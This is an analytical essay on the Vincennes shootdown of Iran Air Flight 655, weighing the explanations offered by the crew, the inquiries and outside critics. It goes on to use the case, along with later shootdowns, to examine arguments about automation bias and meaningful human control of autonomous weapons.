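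The timing is a bigger problem. The system dropped track 4474 no later than about 10:23:45, forty seconds after the operator had called it up. The tactical information coordinator began reporting a descent after that, so he cannot have been reading the A-6's altitude. He also remembered noticing that the airliner's number had changed to 4131 while it was still more than 30 miles away.

A 1993 article from the U.S. Naval Institute objected on different grounds that Rogers had announced he would shoot when the aircraft was still more than 20 miles away, so a number that reappeared at 20 miles could not have prompted that decision. This is right about the announcement, but Rogers then held his fire for more than two minutes, and a false report could have influenced him in that time.

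The mix-up may still be why the crew first thought the aircraft was descending. The missile operator recalled that the altitude was decreasing at about 20 miles. Another man said he had announced a descent over an internal circuit without giving a track number. If the swap did mislead them, it would support Rochlin's view that complex equipment can give operators a false picture that they have little practice in recognising. It would also support Ding's argument that the software should have warned operators whenever it reassigned a number. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, still called the swap only "one possible explanation".

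### Did the crew take distance for height?

Fogarty's suggestion that someone confused range with altitude fits the coordinator's reports better. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away, with no change until 11 miles. After that he called out range and altitude at every mile, and he recalled 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, the rate an operator would have reported by reading the distance in miles as thousands of feet.

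At 12 miles the airliner was at 12,370 feet, so its distance in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were almost the same number, and a listener could easily have mistaken one for the other. From then on the distance fell while the true altitude kept rising. An indicator of climb or descent would probably have exposed the mistake.

This remains an inference. The coordinator testified that he was reporting altitude, and he had apparently read it correctly for several minutes. Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that the ship recorded its radio traffic but not the voices on its internal circuits, so there is no recording of what he said. Confusion over distance also cannot explain the operator who remembered 7,700 feet at 15 miles.

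### Stress and the psychologists

Fogarty's explanation, stress and scenario fulfillment, soon gained support outside the Navy. On 6 October 1988, five psychologists testified to a House Armed Services Committee panel for the American Psychological Association. They concluded that predictable failures of judgment under intense stress, made worse by complex technology, had clearly contributed to the shootdown.

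Roberts, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School who had supervised Dotterway's thesis, objected that the psychologists had based this on the Fogarty report and its endorsements. Fogarty had only suggested that stress was to blame, but the psychologists presented his suggestion as a finding in their testimony. They asked for more research, and Congress authorised a Navy programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Studies from the programme used the Vincennes to illustrate how stress can affect decisions. This research may well help future crews, but it cannot confirm that stress misled the Vincennes crew, because it started from that assumption.

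A Navy medical team that spent three days with the crew was more doubtful. Rogers asked how five people at five consoles could have seen something the data did not support. According to his 1992 book, which Roberts quotes, the team replied that it was "highly implausible" for so many experienced people to share the same distortion. The team found no signs of mental illness and recommended no changes to the crew. Roberts says this team had advised Fogarty, but it left on 7 August, ten days after Fogarty delivered his report, so this may have been a separate visit.

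The team's objection is strong if all five men misread their screens independently, but much weaker if one man made a mistake and the others heard him. The case of the operator whose console gave no altitudes is good evidence that the mistake spread by voice. Scenario fulfillment is therefore still a reasonable explanation of why the coordinator held to his belief and others accepted it, but it does not explain what first made him think the plane was descending.

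Richard Pew, one of the psychologists, looked beyond stress. He told the panel that engineers decide what to automate when they first lay out a system, and that they needed better ways to study its operators at that stage. Ding also cites later studies that explain the mistakes without a shared bias, attributing them to too much information and awkward displays.

Scenario fulfillment and Rochlin's "script" can lead to different remedies. Fogarty proposed that the Navy study stress and consider a psychological profile for people in high-stress jobs. Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators, along with changes to the displays. Rochlin would have asked why a warship's crew needed to be unusually calm to read its displays correctly.

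### The case against the captain

Captain David Carlson of the Sides thought the trouble began with how Rogers used his ship. In the U.S. Naval Institute article, he and his predecessor, Robert Hattan, describe an encounter on 2 June 1988, when an Iranian frigate was searching a merchant ship. Rogers ordered the Sides to take position behind the frigate. Hattan protested that this would inflame the situation, and headquarters released the Sides and told the Vincennes to back off. In his book, Rogers dated the encounter to 14 June and presented himself as cautious. He later agreed that the date was wrong.

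On 3 July, Carlson saw no reason for an Aegis cruiser to chase small boats. The helicopter that came under fire had been too close to them. Its pilot had orders to stay at least four miles away. He admitted under oath that he had flown within two or three miles, but in 1992 he denied it. A Navy film crew on the cruiser's bridge recorded the ship racing past two Iranian boats that showed no sign of attacking.

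Rogers may have received permission to fire before the boats made the turn that was supposed to justify it. He asked for permission at 10:09 Iranian time, saying that the boats were closing in. The cruiser crossed into Iranian waters at about 10:10 and received permission at 10:11. Crowe told Congress in 1992 that the boats had turned towards the ship at "time 42", which is 10:12.

John Barry and Roger Charles made the same case in "Sea of Lies", a Newsweek cover story from July 1992. They blamed an overeager captain and panicked crewmen, and accused the Navy of a cover-up. Crowe called that charge "patently false", but conceded to the House Armed Services Committee on 21 July that the tapes showed the ship entering Iranian waters. He argued that the ship had a right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another country's waters peacefully. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute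 article, Rogers was not crossing those waters to get anywhere.

The ship's position had never been entirely secret. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, used data from American naval officers to place the Vincennes inside Iranian waters in a December 1988 report. The fuller release of the U.S. Department of Defense report also places it there. Rogers continued to deny this and called the dispute "a problem of semantics".

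His defence of the rest of his conduct was stronger. He told the inquiry that the boats had fired on his helicopter, that he had been ready to break off, and that he changed his mind only when they closed in. They were faster than his ship and could rake its decks with rockets and gunfire. He said he had gone north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles. But according to the article, the helicopter could fly three times as fast as the cruiser could sail. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles, but he waited while the airliner kept coming and ignored his warnings. Fogarty found that he had applied the rules of engagement correctly to both the boats and the plane.

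Carlson's argument explains why the crew had so little time, which the theories about consoles and stress do not. The Vincennes had spent about half an hour pursuing the boats at high speed. If Rogers had held back, his officers might have dealt with the airliner without a gun battle and a jammed gun to distract them. But Rogers's aggressiveness does not explain why his crew told him that a climbing aircraft was descending, a false report that a cautious captain could also have received.

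Carlson's account is the most serious challenge to Rochlin, who treated the confusion and danger of that morning as conditions that any warship should be able to handle. If Carlson is right, Rogers helped create those conditions, and attributing the failure to the whole system risks hiding a decision that Rogers could have made differently.

Carlson did not put all the blame on Rogers, however. He thought his own ship had enough information to prevent the shootdown, and he regretted not challenging the F-14 report. He also said punishing Rogers would have meant asking why Admiral Less, the regional commander, had given him permission to fire.

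## How is the case used in arguments about autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Aegis did not work that way on 3 July 1988, but writers on autonomous weapons still discuss the shootdown because the tapes and testimony show in detail how people and an automated system can fail together.

The case seems to offer three conflicting lessons. One is that people trust machines too much. Another is that people make mistakes under stress, so machines should do more of the work. The third, which is closest to Rochlin's view, is that having a person approve each shot does not put people in control.

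### How far Rochlin's own influence goes

Rochlin appears less often in this debate than the Vincennes does. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Bode and Watts discuss the shootdown at length but never cite him. They rely on the Fogarty report, Newsweek, Dotterway's thesis and the 1993 U.S. Naval Institute article.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* cites Rochlin's chapter only in a footnote about the choice of cases. Ding writes there that scholars have studied command and control much less in conventional weapons software than in nuclear weapons, a gap Rochlin complained of in 1990. The notes to Ding's account of the shootdown do not mention Rochlin.

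Other writers share Rochlin's intellectual background. Ding lists several who apply Perrow's theory of normal accidents to military AI, including Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, and John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich instead uses high-reliability organisations as a model for managing the risks. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) draws on both schools to examine how weapons that choose their own targets might cause catastrophic accidents. All of these writers could have reached conclusions like Rochlin's through Perrow or the Berkeley group without reading his chapter, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Ding's footnote is stronger evidence, but it concerns a gap in research, not Rochlin's explanation of the shootdown.

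### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Bode and Watts's clearest example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Its software sorts the objects on its radar into aircraft and several kinds of missile. Once the crew have set it to "ready" in automatic mode, it can fire without further human action, and they have only a few seconds to stop it.

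During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery's software misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot the jet down. The officer who made the decision was 22 and had just finished training. Patriots also shot down a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, and the two incidents killed three airmen.

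The Army had become so confident in the automatic mode that it had cut operators' training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. It taught crews to trust the software, although tests had shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Researchers at the Army's own laboratory later criticised a "blind faith in technology".

The crew of the Vincennes did almost the reverse. Aegis had the airliner's height and transponder signal right, and men in the CIC contradicted it. Bode and Watts note that some analysts call this "under-trust", which means ignoring or overriding good information from a machine. (One passage in their study wrongly says that the display showed the aircraft descending, but they describe it correctly elsewhere.)

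"Under-trust" is not quite right either, because it suggests that the crew considered the machine's reading and rejected it, when Golf Whiskey never looked at it. The identification supervisor also made a mistake that looks like automation bias when he took the stray Mode II reply on his console for the airliner's. Too much trust in a machine may therefore help explain why the crew first suspected an F-14, but not why they later reported that a climbing aircraft was descending.

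Bode and Watts themselves blame the complexity of the interaction between people and machines. That explanation allows for both kinds of mistake, but it is too general to help a designer decide what to change.

### Would more automation have saved the airliner?

The case could be used to argue that if frightened people misread correct data, the ship's Aegis system should have made the decision instead. Fogarty's report lends some support to this argument, since he wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

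Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, argued for more automation on different grounds in 2019. Bode and Watts report that he said weapons had become so fast that there was no alternative to artificial intelligence. *AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American research organisation CNA, found that the problems people commonly fear from military AI carried a low real risk of civilian deaths and friendly fire. It argued that critics misjudge the technology or overlook the larger process in which armed forces use it.

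On 3 July, however, someone still had to decide which combination of height, speed, course and transponder code in the Aegis data justified an attack. A machine that attacked only under Aegis's automatic speed rule would not have fired on the airliner, which was flying far too slowly to trigger the rule.

A machine that followed the officers' own reasoning would have fired about two minutes earlier than Rogers did, because Golf Whiskey's plan was to fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away.

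A machine would have lacked context that the ship's sensors could not supply, such as the flight's late departure and the probable reason for the pilot's silence. It would not have panicked, but it could only have been as good as the model its designers gave it. Rochlin's distinction between control and management applies here, because he doubted that anyone could write a complete model for combat.

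The Patriot shows how such a model can fail. Its designers based the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use around the world rather than on the known threat from Iraq. According to the British inquiry, those broad criteria contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

The loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 is better evidence for automation. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew shot the airliner down over Tehran with a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range air-defence system, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked bases in Iraq housing American troops hours earlier, and the crew's commanders had warned them that cruise missiles were coming. According to an Iranian general, the crew mistook the plane for one. They tried to ask their superiors for permission but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide.

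The air-power analyst Justin Bronk told Bode and Watts that airliners and cruise missiles fly very differently, so the Tor's software would not have confused them. Bode and Watts concluded that the crew were probably operating the system manually. If so, the software might have classified the aircraft better than the crew did. But the system might still have attacked in automatic mode, because by one account it then targets everything it does not recognise as friendly.

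CNA (2018) recommends taking pressure off operators in a different way, by having people make more of the decisions before the fighting starts. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity in an area before planning an operation there. The available data suggest that this and similar measures reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions. For the Vincennes, the equivalent would have been to work out in advance how to recognise and contact airliners leaving Bandar Abbas. That would have helped the crew without giving Aegis any more authority to fire.

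### Does approving each shot put people in control?

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally mean that people must understand and deliberate about an attack. Pressing a "fire" button at a computer's prompt, without understanding why, does not meet this standard.

Many campaigners and some governments want a treaty requiring such control. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the UN talks in Geneva ended in November without a mandate to negotiate one, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. The 128 countries taking part will keep talking until 2028.

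Bode and Watts thought that the diplomats were paying too much attention to future weapons. Armed forces had used automated air defences for decades, and the two authors wanted to know how much control their operators really had. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 countries have used: eleven close-in weapons, which are a last defence for a ship or base, eleven systems that defend a wider area, and six that intercept ballistic missiles. To compare them, they adapted a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

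1. People deliberate about a specific target before they attack it.
2. People choose from a list of targets that a program suggests.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Bode and Watts also recorded, where they could find a figure, how long each system takes to go from detecting a target to attacking it in automatic mode. Five of the close-in weapons, including the Dutch-built Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, take about six seconds. The Russian S-400, which covers a wider area, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts argue that at such speeds the third level turns into the fourth, because a person who is supposed to approve an attack has time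 only to object.

They then studied five shootdowns: Flight 655, Flight 752, the two Patriot incidents and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. A Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard. The launcher was operating without the radar and command vehicles of a full battery, and its crew probably had no link to civilian air traffic data. Older Buks may also have trouble distinguishing airliners from military aircraft, because they were designed for a war with NATO. Nobody has established how much of the attack was automatic.

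Bode and Watts concluded that successive upgrades had made the operators' role both minimal and impossibly complex. Operators do little while the machine works, but they have to notice when it goes wrong and correct it within seconds. Formal human approval can also mean little. A 1987 American law forbids missile defences to use lethal force without an "affirmative human decision", but nobody has defined that phrase. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, wrote that in practice a "warm body" at the control station is enough.

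Bode and Watts argue that for human control to be meaningful, operators need to understand how the system selects targets, where it tends to fail, and what is happening around them, and be able to question the targets it selects. They want international law to require all of this, along with the power to call off an attack.

The Vincennes only partly fits Bode and Watts's argument. Its crew did misunderstand the situation and their equipment, notably the IFF console. But Aegis had not chosen a target, so there was no machine decision for them to question. Rogers and his crew were at the first level of the scale, where people are supposed to have the most control. They also had about seven minutes between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, not the four given in the study.

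The shootdown therefore provides little evidence about weapons that react in six seconds, but it supports the broader point that approval is only as reliable as the information behind it. Rogers hesitated and still approved the wrong attack, because he relied on a few men who were repeating the same mistake. Rochlin had made much the same criticism of the captain's role.

Bode and Watts acknowledge that the catalogue rests on uncertain evidence. Armed forces keep many capabilities secret, manufacturers advertise their successes and rarely publish failed tests, and governments and companies disagree about what "autonomous" means. Rules of engagement are often unknown, and a weapon that can fire automatically may seldom be allowed to. Bode and Watts studied only incidents that ended badly, which cannot show how often operators have stopped mistaken attacks. They infer from how states use these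 weapons that states have come to accept a smaller role for people, and they admit that policymakers have not said so openly.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, offered one reply to them in 2020, writing that systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. They work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they fire at munitions, not people, and a person can override them. A British defence minister had similarly told Parliament in 2014 that a person had to authorise even the Phalanx to fire.

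This reply is reasonable for a close-in weapon that fires at a missile heading for a ship on the open sea, because the crew can decide in advance when to switch it on and has few alternatives in a six-second attack. The reply is much weaker near a civilian airport, where an airliner may fall within limits that seemed safe on paper. Bode and Watts answer that such restrictions had failed in the incidents they studied, and that a few seconds are too short for a meaningful override.

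Tighter human control also has drawbacks. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from the Air Force before firing. Hawley wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask first.

### The Gettysburg

A more recent shootdown shows the same problem with newer equipment. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter in the Red Sea. The jet was preparing to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman after an attack by Yemen's Houthi rebels. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot saw the missile leave the cruiser and at first thought it was aimed at a Houthi drone or cruise missile. The Gettysburg also fired at a second fighter and narrowly missed.

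Janes reported that the Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page investigation that found a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, which Seawaves reprinted, mentions a lack of "integrated training opportunities".

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that several systems had malfunctioned, including the radar on an E-2D Hawkeye surveillance plane. The returning fighters therefore appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the team in the combat information center believed they were enemy anti-ship missiles.

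The screens showed only "unknown", and the crew inferred the identity themselves, much as the crew of the Vincennes had supplied the label "F-14". This was therefore not a simple case of automation bias. It is also poor evidence for leaving the decision to the machine, which had failed to recognise American aircraft. The jet was shot down even though people could have held their fire.

The two inquiries differed most on the equipment. Fogarty had largely cleared Aegis, but after the Gettysburg incident the Navy blamed both equipment and training and spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Rochlin had wanted the Navy to examine the ship, its machines and its crew together, and the later investigation came closer to doing so.
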